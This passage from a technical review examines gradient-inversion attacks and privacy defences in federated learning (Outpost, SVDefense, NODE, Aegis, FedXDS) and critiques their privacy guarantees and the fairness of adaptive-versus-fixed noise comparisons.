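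Outpost offers no ε either, and its design rules one out. A client that takes a single step sends 60% of the entries as exact zeros, and their positions depend on its images. Different images would put the zeros elsewhere, so an observer could tell the two sets apart with certainty. The client also never clips its gradient, so no fixed amount of noise could hide one record. Clipping and adding noise before pruning, as GDPFed+ does, would avoid both problems.

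### How well Outpost stops the attacks

Wang and colleagues tested Outpost under conditions meant to make the attack as easy as possible. A single client trained on a few images in the first round, starting from weights between −0.5 and 0.5. They reported the attacker's best result from ten attempts. Outpost did not get the best similarity score in every case, but the images the attacker recovered were very noisy.

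If the accuracy tests started from standard weights, as ordinary training does, then Outpost added far more noise in the protection tests than in the accuracy tests. In that case, the images do not show how well the defence works at the noise level that reduced accuracy by only 2% or 3%. Tests on a pretrained ResNet-18, which kept its normal weights, are more informative. In those tests, Outpost and GradDefense still made the recovered images much worse. Pruning 80% of the entries helped least, and the baseline's strong noise helped most.

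### How much protection realistic training needs

Wang and colleagues chose a light defence because they believe that gradient inversion is a limited threat in real deployments. They give several reasons:

- The server receives the sum of many local steps. An attacker who knows the learning rate can estimate the average gradient from it, but the estimate fails if the client uses momentum, weight decay or a changing learning rate.
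- An attacker who tries to match the whole update instead has to know the number of images, the batch size, the training settings and preferably the labels.
- Methods for inferring labels from a gradient work poorly when several images share a label, which is common when each client holds only a few classes.

Their experiments support this. Even two local steps, each on one image, made the reconstructions visibly worse than one step did. With a batch of 16 images, the better of the two attacks recovered only one, even without a defence.

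They also found an error in the published code of the attacks on deeper networks. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs using the average and spread of the current batch during training, and stored averages afterwards. The code computed the victim's gradient with the stored averages, although a client in training would use the average and spread of its current batch. When Wang and colleagues corrected this, the attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets. On pretrained ones it still recovered traces, such as a red round object or the outline of a four-legged animal.

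These results agree with those of Du and colleagues and Valadi and colleagues, but newer attacks weaken the argument when clients take only one step. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* includes tests of CI-Net, an attack that searches with the help of an image-generating network. On an undefended ResNet-18 trained in batches of 16, its reconstructions scored 0.99 for structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means two images are identical. The ResNet-18 used sigmoid activations, which make gradients easier to invert, and its clients sent a gradient after every step. The clients in Google's keyboard system take several steps between messages and are much less exposed.

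### Attackers who know the defence

A mask can look effective because the test attack was designed for unmasked gradients. A curious server usually knows which defence its clients use, since it often supplies the software. Four studies therefore tested attackers who take the defence into account.

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, examined Soteria and two other defences without formal guarantees. All three failed against attackers who knew their design, and early in training the attackers recovered nearly perfect images. Protection improved as the model trained, so a defence tested only on a finished model can look much safer than it is. Balunović and colleagues recommend testing throughout training.

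In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that if an attacker has some data similar to the clients', pruning 99% of a gradient, reducing each entry to its sign, or adding a manually chosen amount of noise all protect images and text much less than earlier tests suggested. They used batches of at most four examples, which favour the attacker. Their results also suggest that the limit ε may be closer to the real leakage than researchers assumed, so a large ε deserves more concern than failed attacks imply.

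Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, gave the attacker an image generator trained on public pictures. The attacker could still recover high-resolution images under both pruning and Soteria's mask. Li and colleagues caution that results from their two datasets and chosen settings may not generalize.

Luo, Yau and Song measured the difference in *SVDefense* (2026) by attacking gradients from MNIST digits twice, first with a standard attack and then with one that accounted for the defence. The table gives LPIPS scores, where lower means the attack worked better.

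| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker takes account of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Soteria, masking 80% of the layer | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Pruning the smallest 75% and the largest 5% | 0.62 | 0.03 |

For ordinary pruning, the typical pixel error fell from about 23% of the brightness range to less than 2%. Masks are vulnerable because the entries they keep are still exact, and anyone who receives the gradient can see where the zeros are.

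Luo and colleagues also tested CENSOR, which replaces gradients with random ones perpendicular to the originals. Its designers recommend using it only in the first few passes over the data, which leaves later gradients unprotected. Keeping it on throughout training lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Wang and colleagues and Balunović and colleagues both found that leakage risk falls during training. It does not disappear, though, so a schedule that reduces protection to zero needs evidence that the later rounds are safe.

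### SVDefense: more protection for clients with unbalanced data

Luo and colleagues concluded that a defence should change every entry of the gradient irreversibly. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. After local training, the client gives more weight to the parts of each layer with large gradients, so that they lose less in the next step. It then decomposes the layer's update, keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest.

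The number of patterns that a client keeps depends on its data. In their tests on MNIST, clients whose images came mostly from a few classes were easier to attack. Such clients also have updates in which a few patterns dominate. Luo and colleagues measure this with the entropy $e$ of the squared strengths, which is low when a few patterns dominate and high when many contribute equally. The client then keeps enough patterns to reach a share T of the total squared strength:

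$$T = 1 - \exp(-0.3\,e)$$

At an entropy of 2 the client keeps about 45% of the total, and at 4.5 about 74%, so a client with unbalanced data sends less information. With a fixed share of 80%, protection got worse as the data became less balanced, while the adaptive rule kept it more stable. Luo and colleagues also found that the adaptive rule gave a better combination of accuracy and communication savings than any of the fixed shares they tested, from 10% to 90%.

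Each client sends the entropy to the server unprotected, because the server uses it to give clients with balanced data more influence. From a low value, the server can infer that a client's data are unbalanced, which could reveal a hospital's speciality.

The theorem that Luo and colleagues present as evidence of stronger protection also doesn't guarantee it. The theorem assumes an attack whose expected error stays below some limit and shows that this limit rises when the client discards patterns. The error itself can stay the same when its upper limit rises. To guarantee protection, a theorem would have to show that the error cannot fall below a certain level.

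In the main experiments, the attacker targeted single images in the first round. Attackers took account of pruning and Soteria but used standard attacks against the noise-based defences and SVDefense, which Luo and colleagues argue are not open to the same countermeasures. These are the LPIPS scores, where higher means better protection:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.01 |
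| Pruning | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Soteria | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Outpost | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Fixed normal noise, scale 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SVDefense | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Outpost had the best protection score on CIFAR-10 but protected handwritten characters poorly. The ranking on CIFAR-10 also depends on the measure, since the typical pixel error was about 13% with Outpost and 23% with fixed noise. Outpost's accuracy stayed close to that of undefended training, while fixed noise lowered accuracy severely, for example from 78.0% to 53.5% in recognising spoken commands. Outpost thus kept more accuracy but often gave less protection. Weaker fixed noise might have done the same, but Luo and colleagues tested only one noise level per task in these comparisons.

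SVDefense reached 79.9% on the spoken commands, slightly better than training without a defence. Part of this gain may come from how the server weights clients, which could also improve an undefended model. The weighting assumes that the clients' combined data are balanced, which is true of standard benchmarks but often not in practice. Discarding patterns also reduced communication by 24% to 49% across the four tasks.

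Luo and colleagues tested SVDefense once against a stronger attacker, who had data from the same distribution as the client's. SVDefense scored 0.65 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.57 for normal noise and 0.55 for Outpost. They consider this attacker unrealistic because someone who already had such data would have little reason to attack. However, a server could well have public photographs or medical scans that resemble its clients' data and still want to see a particular patient's scan.

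### NODE: noise that follows the gradient

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* treats a defence as a controller $C(g)$ that changes the gradient $g$ at each training step. Pruning, Soteria and DP noise are different choices of $C$. The framework requires the final model to be about as good as it would be without the defence, and any image an attacker recovers to be far from the real one.

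Under standard assumptions about the error function, adding noise of a fixed size leaves a permanent gap between the trained model and the best one. Fu and colleagues lowered their noise over time for the same reason, since gradients shrink during training. NODE, the defence that the paper proposes, instead scales the noise to the current gradient $g$ and adds it only in directions perpendicular to $g$:

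$$g' = g + n, \qquad n \perp g, \qquad \lVert n\rVert = \lVert g\rVert \tan\theta$$

The angle θ between the true and the altered gradient stays the same throughout training. At the recommended setting, cos θ = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. Because the noise shrinks along with the gradient, in theory no permanent gap remains.

The experiments used three clients that each took one step per round with a batch of 16 and faced five existing attacks. For CIFAR-10, the table gives SSIM scores, where lower means better protection:

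| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Average SSIM, five attacks | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% | 89.66 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Soteria | 89.20 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Outpost | 61.68 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Fixed noise of 0.004 | 85.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| NODE, cos θ = 0.2 | 90.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| NODE, cos θ = 0.1 | 89.31 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Outpost lost almost 30 points of accuracy here, compared with 2.19% in its designers' own test. The number of local steps is a likely reason, since a client that takes one step per round always alters its gradient, while a client that takes 78 steps leaves most of its gradients unchanged. Outpost also hardly hindered CI-Net. On chest X-rays it lost only about 3 points of accuracy, but CI-Net's reconstructions still scored 0.92. Outpost therefore seems suited to the long local training for which Wang and colleagues designed it, where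 the attacks are weak even without a defence.

NODE did much better than fixed noise in these tests, but the claim that it matches the privacy guarantee of DP noise does not hold. The claim depends on no single record's gradient being longer than some multiple $b$ of the average gradient. Late in training, the gradients of different records can cancel. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero, so no value of $b$ is large enough.

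Even when the assumption holds, the altered gradient reveals the exact length of the true one. At cos θ = 0.1, the altered gradient is always ten times as long, because the noise is perpendicular to the true gradient and its length is a fixed multiple of the true gradient's. If adding one patient's record changes the length of the average gradient from 1 to 1.01, the client sends a vector of length 10.1 instead of 10. Anyone who sees it can tell the two cases apart with certainty, so no finite ε holds. NODE shares this flaw with other schemes that let a client scale the noise to its own update.

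The paper's safety theorem also covers only an attacker who treats the altered gradient as the true one. It gives a minimum distance between the real image and any image whose ordinary gradient equals the altered one. An attacker who knows that the client added noise would not look for such an image, so the minimum distance does not apply. The five attacks in the experiments all predate NODE, and the paper does not test one that takes NODE into account. It compares NODE with only two levels of fixed noise, 0.001 and 0.004, and reports no ε for either.

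## Aegis: hiding real gradients among synthetic ones

The tests of Outpost, SVDefense and NODE all assumed that the server sends out the correct model. A server that alters the model before sending it can recover many training examples at once, even when secure aggregation hides each client's update. Aegis defends against such servers with decoy gradients, which each client computes on synthetic examples.

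### How an altered model gets past secure aggregation

The altered model contains a fully connected layer that sorts examples into bins, for instance by average brightness. The server can divide gradients to recover an example exactly if it is alone in its bin, but otherwise gets a blend of the examples in that bin. The attack therefore works best when the batch is small compared with the number of bins, k, which equals the number of neurons in the layer. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, k was 1,024.

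Secure aggregation hides which client an example came from, but the example remains in the sum. Ten clients with 64 examples each produce the same sum as one batch of 640, and with 1,024 bins, more than half of these examples would still be alone in their bins. The server can also send each client a different model, so that their examples land in separate bins or every client but one returns an update of zero. Clients could block this by checking that they all received the same model, but the check would not stop an attack that uses a layer with enough bins for all the clients' examples.

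### Filling the bins with decoys

In Aegis, each client does the following:

1. Before training, it creates synthetic images with a public image generator (Stable Diffusion 2.0 in the experiments), using the labels in its own data as prompts. It discards images that differ too much from its real ones and stores the rest for all later rounds.
2. In every local epoch, it trains on its real examples as usual, in batches of size B.
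3. At the end of each epoch, it computes a decoy gradient on all M synthetic images and takes one training step with it.
4. After the last epoch, it sends the total change in its weights to the server.

The sizing rule is B + M > k, so that there are more examples than bins. With B = 64 and k = 1,024, this requires at least 961 synthetic images. Zhang and colleagues used 2,048.

They treat k as a limit beyond which the attack collapses, but examples fall into bins roughly at random, so some are still alone in a bin even when there are more examples than bins. If all bins are equally likely, a given example among n is alone with probability $(1-1/k)^{n-1}$. When n equals k, this is about 37%, which Wang and Li (2025) also derive in *Hear No Evil*. The table compares the formula with the share of images the attack recovered, averaged over the three medical datasets.

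| Synthetic images M | Chance that a real image is alone | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 83% |
| 512 | 57% | 47% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 26% |
| 1,536 | 21% | 16% |
| 2,048 | 13% | 10% |

The measured rates follow the formula but are about a fifth lower. Using 1,024 synthetic images met the sizing rule but still exposed a quarter of the real ones, and lowering the chance of exposure to 1% would take about 4,650. The server can also widen the layer. With 10,000 bins, 81% of the real images would be alone in their bins even with 2,048 synthetic images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that M has to grow with k, but don't say how clients should choose M when they don't know k.

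Jeter, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made collisions more reliable in an earlier defence, *OASIS*, by having clients add rotated, flipped and sheared copies of their real images to the batch. They argue that the server cannot isolate an image if another one activates exactly the same neurons. A copy turned by 90 degrees has the same average brightness as the original, so the two always share a bin when the server sorts by brightness. One copy then guarantees a collision that Aegis needs thousands of decoys to produce by chance. But a server that sorts by another quantity, such as the brightness of the left half, can separate the copy from the original. A server could similarly attack Aegis by looking for a quantity that separates generated images from real ones, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

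### Does the model still learn from real data?

Zhang and colleagues describe the mixing of real and synthetic gradients in two ways that disagree. In their algorithm, the client takes a normal step for each real batch and then one step of its own for the synthetic images. A CIFAR-10 client with 500 images would take eight real steps for each synthetic one. In their convergence analysis, the two gradients $g$ and $g'$ count in proportion to the number of examples:

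$$\tilde g = (1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\, g', \qquad \lambda = \frac{M}{B+M} = \frac{2048}{2112} \approx 0.97$$

With a weight of 97% on synthetic data, the model would learn almost entirely from generated images. Its accuracy would depend on how well the generator imitates the hospital's own scans, which is hardest to do for rare diseases.

With separate steps, the model learns mostly from real data, but the decoys hide much less. Each step averages over its own batch, so a real image has a weight of 1/64 and a synthetic one 1/2048, a ratio of 32 to 1. A bin with one real image and the average of two synthetic ones would return a blend that is about 94% real if the three have similar errors. The decoys work only if every image counts equally, which again gives synthetic images 97% of the weight. The measured recovery rates are consistent with equal weights. If the accuracy figures come from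 the algorithm with separate steps, no single version of Aegis achieved both the reported accuracy and the reported recovery rates.

The convergence theorem assumes strongly convex error functions, which have a single minimum and curve upwards everywhere. For such functions, the gap to the best model shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, and a mismatch between real and synthetic data only makes the constants larger. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover neural networks, so it does not settle how much performance the model loses.

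This cannot be right even for convex problems, because a lasting mismatch shifts the point where training settles. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, every real example is 0, every synthetic one is 1, and the error on an example $x$ is $(w-x)^2/2$. The best weight for the real data is 0. The mixed gradient is $0.03w + 0.97(w-1)$, which is zero at $w = 0.97$, so training settles there however long it runs. The proof assumes the mismatch is random and averages out, but it is a constant bias in one direction.

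### Test results

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each holding at most five classes of images, with ten clients per round and three local epochs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Aegis stayed closest to the accuracy of undefended training and finished with higher accuracy than all other defences. Noise slowed training the most. The table shows final accuracy on three datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and the share of CIFAR-10 images that the attack recovered. An image counts as recovered if its typical pixel error is below about 13% of the brightness range.

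| Defence | CIFAR-10 images recovered (%) | Accuracy, chest X-rays (%) | Accuracy, abdominal CT (%) | Accuracy, colon tissue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 57.3 |
| Aegis | 12.5 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 57.2 |
| Soteria | 81.3 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| Pruning 80% | 64.1 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Outpost | 79.7 | 49.0 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Noise, "ε = 1" | 84.4 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 46.2 |

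Aegis looks far better than the others on both measures, but the accuracy figures are odd. Four defences each lost the same amount of accuracy on all three medical datasets: 2.0 points for Soteria, 3.9 for pruning, 6.8 for Outpost and 11.1 for noise. Separate training runs on different kinds of images would rarely match to a tenth of a point, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why these did.

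The noise baseline cannot have provided the ε = 1 guarantee it was labeled with. The attack still recovered 84% of the images, with a typical pixel error of less than 0.1%. At ε = 1, an attacker who is 50% sure that an image was in the batch can become at most 73% sure, which rules out near-perfect copies of most images. Zhang and colleagues set the formal sensitivity to 0.0001 without explaining the choice, so the noise was probably far too weak. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Aegis would perform relative to properly calibrated noise.

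The attack also seems to have had easier conditions than the federated setting implies. The recovery rates without a defence are exact multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the attacker worked on a single batch. The clients trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and so should spoil the division that recovers an image. The copies were still near-perfect, which suggests that the attacker received a plain gradient instead of the result of three epochs of training.

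Aegis lowered the recovery rate of all three attacks tested on CIFAR-10, but attackers still recovered about one image in eight, with a typical pixel error of about 4%. A hospital could hardly accept that for its patients' scans. Switching between four image generators changed accuracy and recovery only slightly.

Soteria needed 5.5 hours for 100 rounds on MNIST, while Outpost needed less than nine minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that Aegis was much faster than Soteria and competitive with the light defences. Aegis still has to process 2,048 extra images per epoch, about four times as many as a CIFAR-10 client holds. Generating each synthetic image took about five seconds on their workstation, so one client needs almost three hours before training starts. For 100 clients, that is 12 days of computing, which the reported training times evidently leave out.

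Aegis adapts the content of the decoys to each client by using labels as prompts and filtering the synthetic images against real ones. It does not adapt the strength of protection to the client, the round or the sensitivity of the data. The choice of prompts can also leak information. If the decoys recovered from a hospital's gradients all show one disease, whoever runs the server can infer that the hospital treats it. If too many synthetic images fail the filter, the client may fine-tune the generator on its own data, and the decoys may then resemble real patients.

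Aegis reports no ε, and its design doesn't guarantee one. The client does not clip its real gradients or add noise, and it reuses the same decoys in every round. An attacker who knows the decoys can subtract their contribution to get the unprotected update.

### FedXDS: masking the images themselves

*FedXDS* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) combines a data-dependent mask with calibrated noise for a different purpose, to let clients share some of their data. Sharing helps when clients hold very different data, because their updates then conflict. The clients first train together for ten rounds. Each client then uses the resulting model to score how much each pixel in its images contributed to the prediction, sets the less relevant pixels to zero, adds Gaussian noise, and shares the images with everyone.

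On CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among ten clients, this raised accuracy from 72.9% to 83.5%. Attacks on the shared images also succeeded less often than attacks on unmasked images with the same noise. However, clients still send their ordinary updates unprotected, so a server that alters the model can attack those updates.

The guarantee is a variant called metric privacy, which allows more leakage the further apart two images are. With $d(x,x')$ as the distance between the images $x$ and $x'$,

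$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta$$

The amount of noise depends on how much masking can increase the distance between two images. Hoefler and colleagues argue that masking never increases it, because setting the same pixels to zero in both images cannot move them farther apart. But their algorithm computes a separate mask for each image, so the zeroed pixels can differ.

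Suppose each image has two pixels and the mask keeps the brighter one. The images (0.80, 0.79) and (0.79, 0.80) are only 0.014 apart, but masking turns them into (0.80, 0) and (0, 0.80), which are 1.13 apart, an 80-fold increase. This factor grows without limit as the original images get closer together. At the default ε = 20 and an assumed δ of 10⁻⁵, the published formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 per pixel. An attacker who initially considers both images equally likely could then identify the correct one 99% of the time, whereas the stated guarantee limits this to about 57%.

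Neither the main text nor the supplement of *FedXDS* rules this out. The supplement repeats the argument with a single mask and presents adapting masks to each image as an advantage. Adding noise to the whole image first and computing the mask from the noisy version would fix the problem, but the mask would be less accurate.

The guarantee would fail even with a fixed mask, because the privacy loss from normal noise grows with the square of the distance between two images, while the definition allows it to grow only in proportion to that distance. With the same noise, two images at a distance of 3 would need a δ of about 0.9, and unrelated CIFAR-10 images are usually much further apart.

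### Can clients detect an altered model?

At least for the known attacks, two 2025 studies contradict Zhang and colleagues' assumption that clients cannot reliably tell an altered model from an ordinary one.

Wang and Li, who also worked on Outpost, point out that inserting a layer often fails even without a defence. If the client's software already defines the model, standard tools either report an error when the server's weights don't match or ignore the extra layer. For other alterations, they propose that before each round the client take five training steps on 128 of its examples and check whether the statistics of the most vulnerable layers change abnormally. The test took less than a second on a powerful workstation. They report detailed detection results for only one attack on one network, where the warning score was about 10¹¹, compared with less than 4,000 in normal training.

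*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) studies four newer attacks that change a model's weights but not its structure. One of them, Scale-MIA, is among the three attacks Aegis was designed to stop. Scale-MIA sorts examples into bins by giving all neurons in a layer the same weights and setting their thresholds in rising order. Ordinary training practically never produces such a layer, so a client can detect it by checking how much the neurons differ and whether the thresholds are sorted.

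Other attacks find their altered weights by optimisation and leave no such pattern. To detect these, Carletti and colleagues have the client keep the model it trained in its last round and compare that model's error on its own data with the error of the new model from the server. When a server sent an altered model in round 150 of their test, the client's accuracy collapsed. The check needs a trusted earlier model, so it cannot protect a client in its first round, when Zhang and colleagues expect an attack to be easiest to hide.

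A hospital that runs its own software could make these checks with almost no effort before spending hours generating decoys. The checks are less useful on phones, where the company that runs the server usually also writes the app. A dishonest company could leave out both the checks and Aegis.

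## What a fair comparison with fixed noise requires

Most papers on adaptive protection report that it beats fixed noise, but they chose the fixed noise in very different ways. The table shows their comparisons side by side. Some schemes adapt using only public information, so the adaptation itself adds no privacy loss.

| Scheme | What adapts | Signal | Privacy cost of the signal | Fixed baseline | Gain over the baseline |
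|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile clipping | Clipping threshold | Noisy count of short updates | Counted | Best of five thresholds | −4.6 to +0.2 points |
| Quantile clipping in Gboard | Clipping threshold | Noisy count of short updates | Counted | Threshold estimated in trial runs | None, or slightly negative |
| Adap DP-FL | Threshold and noise | Clients' gradient lengths, validation error | Doubtful | Three noise levels, one threshold | +1.3 and +2.3 points |
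| LaDP-FL | Noise by layer | Clients' weights | Not counted | Another adaptive method | +2.3 points |
| Saving for later rounds | Spending by round | Declared budgets | Budgets treated as fixed | Too few training rounds | +3.1 to +12.0 points |
| Optimal schedule | Noise by round | Public data | None | Even spending | +0.8 points, nearly matched by a simple rule |
| Individual budgets | Sampling rate or threshold by record | Declared budgets | Budgets treated as fixed | Tuned, but strictest ε for all | +1.0 to +5.3 points |
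| GDPFed+ | Sampling rate and noise by group | Declared budgets | Budgets treated as fixed | Strictest ε for all, no smaller threshold tried | +4.0 to +30.3 points |
| PAC-DP | Threshold by client | Public data, declared budgets | Budgets treated as fixed | One threshold for all clients | Up to 26% |
| Outpost | Noise and pruning by layer and step | Clients' weights and gradients | No ε | Noise level set by hand | Kept 97–98% of undefended accuracy, against 83–92% |
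| SVDefense | Share of the update that a client keeps | Client's update | No ε | One noise level per task | +26.4 points on spoken commands |
| NODE | Length of the noise | Current gradient | No valid ε | Two noise levels | +4.3 points |
| Aegis | Content of the decoys | Client's labels and images | No ε | Noise with a wrong ε | +10.8 to +11.3 points |

Every gain above ten points comes from a test with a weak fixed baseline. Quantile clipping gained almost nothing over the best fixed threshold found by search, in a test that also counted the privacy loss from its adaptive signal. The tests use different tasks and attackers, so this pattern does not prove that the other gains would vanish under a stricter test.

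### What can inflate a gain

The most common problem is an untuned baseline. For instance, Kiani and colleagues' method lost most of its lead on MNIST when they doubled the number of rounds. Adaptive rules also have constants, such as Adap DP-FL's clipping factor, which their designers usually tune. A fair test gives both methods the same number of tuning trials and tunes the learning rate and the number of rounds as well as C and z. It also helps to include other adaptive rules, as Zhou and colleagues did when they ran quantile clipping alongside their fixed threshold.

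An adaptive rule that reads private statistics without counting them toward its privacy loss has more information than a fixed rule with the same stated ε. The stated values may also cover different periods or protect different units. LaDP-FL's ε covers one round, while Kiani and colleagues' covers the whole run. Adap DP-FL protects individual records, while Gboard protects whole clients. The comparison is fair only if both methods protect the same unit and have the same total ρ over the whole run.

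Chance can also produce a gain. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds at ε = 1. Accuracy averaged 42.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points and a gap of 5.49 points between the best and worst runs. By their rule of thumb, detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes about 16 pairs of runs, and detecting half that gain takes 64. Most of the federated papers that state a number of runs used three.

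They also simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times and presents the best three results as those of a new method. At ε = 1, the "new" method beat three random runs of the same method in 397 of 1,000 trials, where a win meant that the averages differed by more than the two standard deviations combined. A paired t-test, which compares the methods run by run, wrongly favored the "new" method in 186 trials. Selecting a seed also breaks the privacy guarantee, because the seed determines the noise and the noise has to be unpredictable.

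Results on a few small image sets may not carry over to other data. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated 11 published methods for private central training and obtained results consistent with all the papers, but only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or networks. In one paper, fine-tuning only a network's first and last layers had worked best. With a different network and more varied datasets, this did no better than fine-tuning the last layer alone, and sometimes did worse.

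A gain at a loose budget may also disappear at a strict one. In the same study, training on several altered copies of each image improved accuracy by 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 points at ε = 1 and only 0.2 points at ε = 0.1. Most of the federated gains above come from budgets between 1 and 30.

### An evaluation with budgets of 100 to 200

*Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (Varsani, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, has several of these problems. Varsani divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, trained for 200 rounds and gave each client a budget between ε = 100 and ε = 200 per round, with δ = 0.01. At ε = 100, one client's update can make a result up to 10⁴³ times as likely, so the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection even for a single round. The thesis multiplies the budget by the number of rounds, which gives totals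 of 20,000 to 40,000.

The adaptive rule lowers a client's ε when the global model's accuracy stalls and the client's model resembles the global one. The privacy accounting does not cover the rule's use of these two signals. In practice the rule changed ε little, for example from 200 to about 180. Varsani concludes that an adaptive budget protects privacy without sacrificing accuracy, but compared it with a fixed budget only on total ε, not on accuracy.

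The thesis tests three versions of the rule. The first adds Laplace noise and the second adds normal noise. Both assume that no update is longer than 1, but neither clips the updates to make this true. The third clips to an adaptive threshold and adds normal noise. Laplace noise gave the best accuracy at every privacy budget, and adaptive clipping gave the worst.

Differences in the amount of noise can explain both results. At ε = 150, the printed formulas give a standard deviation of 0.009 for Laplace noise and 0.015 for normal noise. Laplace noise needs a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the weights. For a million weights, this sum can be 1,000 times the norm, but the thesis set the limit on each to 1. Adaptive clipping started from a threshold of 5, so it began with about five times as much noise as the version that only assumed a limit of 1.

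Varsani also lowered the assumed limit from 1 to 0.5 at ε = 150. Accuracy rose from 62% to 72% with Laplace noise and from 45% to 60% with normal noise. The updates had not changed, but the system added half as much noise, based on an assumption that nobody had checked.

### The privacy cost of finding the best fixed setting

Comparisons can also be unfair to adaptive rules. A researcher who tries ten fixed thresholds on private data and reports only the best run's ε leaves out the privacy loss from the other nine runs.

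*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows that the chosen value of a hyperparameter can reveal information about the data. Papernot and Steinke tuned the one hyperparameter of a simple classifier on 40 artificial points, then added eight outliers and tuned it again. The best value changed, so anyone who saw the published value could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

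The obvious remedy is to count every run. With ten runs, each gets a tenth of the total ρ, which multiplies z by √10, or about 3.2, before any effect of sampling. For some algorithms this cost is unavoidable, because releasing the best of m runs can really use m times the ε of one run. Papernot and Steinke avoid it by making the number of runs random:

1. Draw the number of runs K from a chosen probability distribution.
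2. For each run, pick one of the candidate settings at random and train privately with it.
3. Release only the best model and its setting.

An observer then cannot tell whether a good result came from the data or from a long search. If each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 2ε when K follows a logarithmic distribution. Liu and Talwar had proved 3ε for another distribution in 2019. For normal noise, take runs with ρ = 0.1 each and an average of ten runs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the published formula gives these bounds:

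| What the operator counts | Bound on ε |
|---|---|
| One run only | 2.2 |
| Random number of runs, ten on average | 3.6 |
| All of exactly ten runs | 7.8 |

The search with the lower privacy loss is also less reliable, because this distribution gives it a 27% chance of stopping after a single run. A Poisson distribution makes very short searches much rarer, and it gave the best results in Papernot and Steinke's test. Their proof does not cover searches that use earlier results to choose the next setting.

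Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, confirmed that the general bound cannot be improved for arbitrary private algorithms, but proved a smaller privacy loss for training with clipped gradients and normal noise. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, let the operator search over privacy budgets too. The total privacy loss, including the search, is then at most twice the budget of the released model.

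Other methods avoid the search. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes a method that devotes about 1% of the privacy budget to a noisy measure of the model's error and uses that measure to adjust settings during training. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that default settings, where good ones exist, use none of the privacy budget.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DC-SGD*, measured how much the accounting matters. Their method, DC-SGD-E, builds a noisy histogram of gradient lengths during central training and picks the threshold with the smallest expected error from clipping and noise together. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, in percent:

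| Method | Settings tried | Tuning not counted | Every tuning run counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10 | 43.72 | 33.30 |
| Quantile clipping | 45 | 44.15 | 25.73 |
| DC-SGD-E | 1 | 44.07 | 43.92 |

When tuning runs are not counted, the three methods perform equally well within the variation between runs. When every run is counted, DC-SGD-E leads by more than 10 points, and quantile clipping does worse than the fixed threshold because it has two constants to tune. This comparison is harsh on quantile clipping, though, since Andrew and colleagues recommend default values for both constants.

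Wei and colleagues also left out the baseline that needs the least tuning, a fixed threshold at a default value. They cite earlier work in which C = 1 consistently gave strong results once the learning rate had been tuned. DC-SGD-E also needs default values, for its histogram, and the experiments tested these on the same kinds of data. An operator who reuses a threshold from a similar task, as Google could for its keyboard languages, also avoids tuning the threshold.

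### Larger cohorts and pretraining

At a fixed ε, cohort size and pretraining affect accuracy more than most adaptive rules do. Without DP, many steps on small batches train a model about as well as fewer steps on large ones, up to a critical batch size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) explains that this equivalence fails under DP because every step adds new noise. Bao and Bindschaedler found that large batches with high noise multipliers consistently worked best in their experiments.

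Daly and colleagues measure signal against noise by dividing the cohort size by z. This ratio rises as the cohort grows, but drops suddenly when some phones have to take part in one more round. With their 11.8 million uploads and 5,000 rounds, cohorts of up to about 7,080 phones keep every phone to three rounds. Daly and colleagues advise operators to choose a cohort size just below one of these drops. Enlarging an already very large cohort also brings smaller and smaller gains in learning per round. They tested only one configuration per model, so a better balance may exist.

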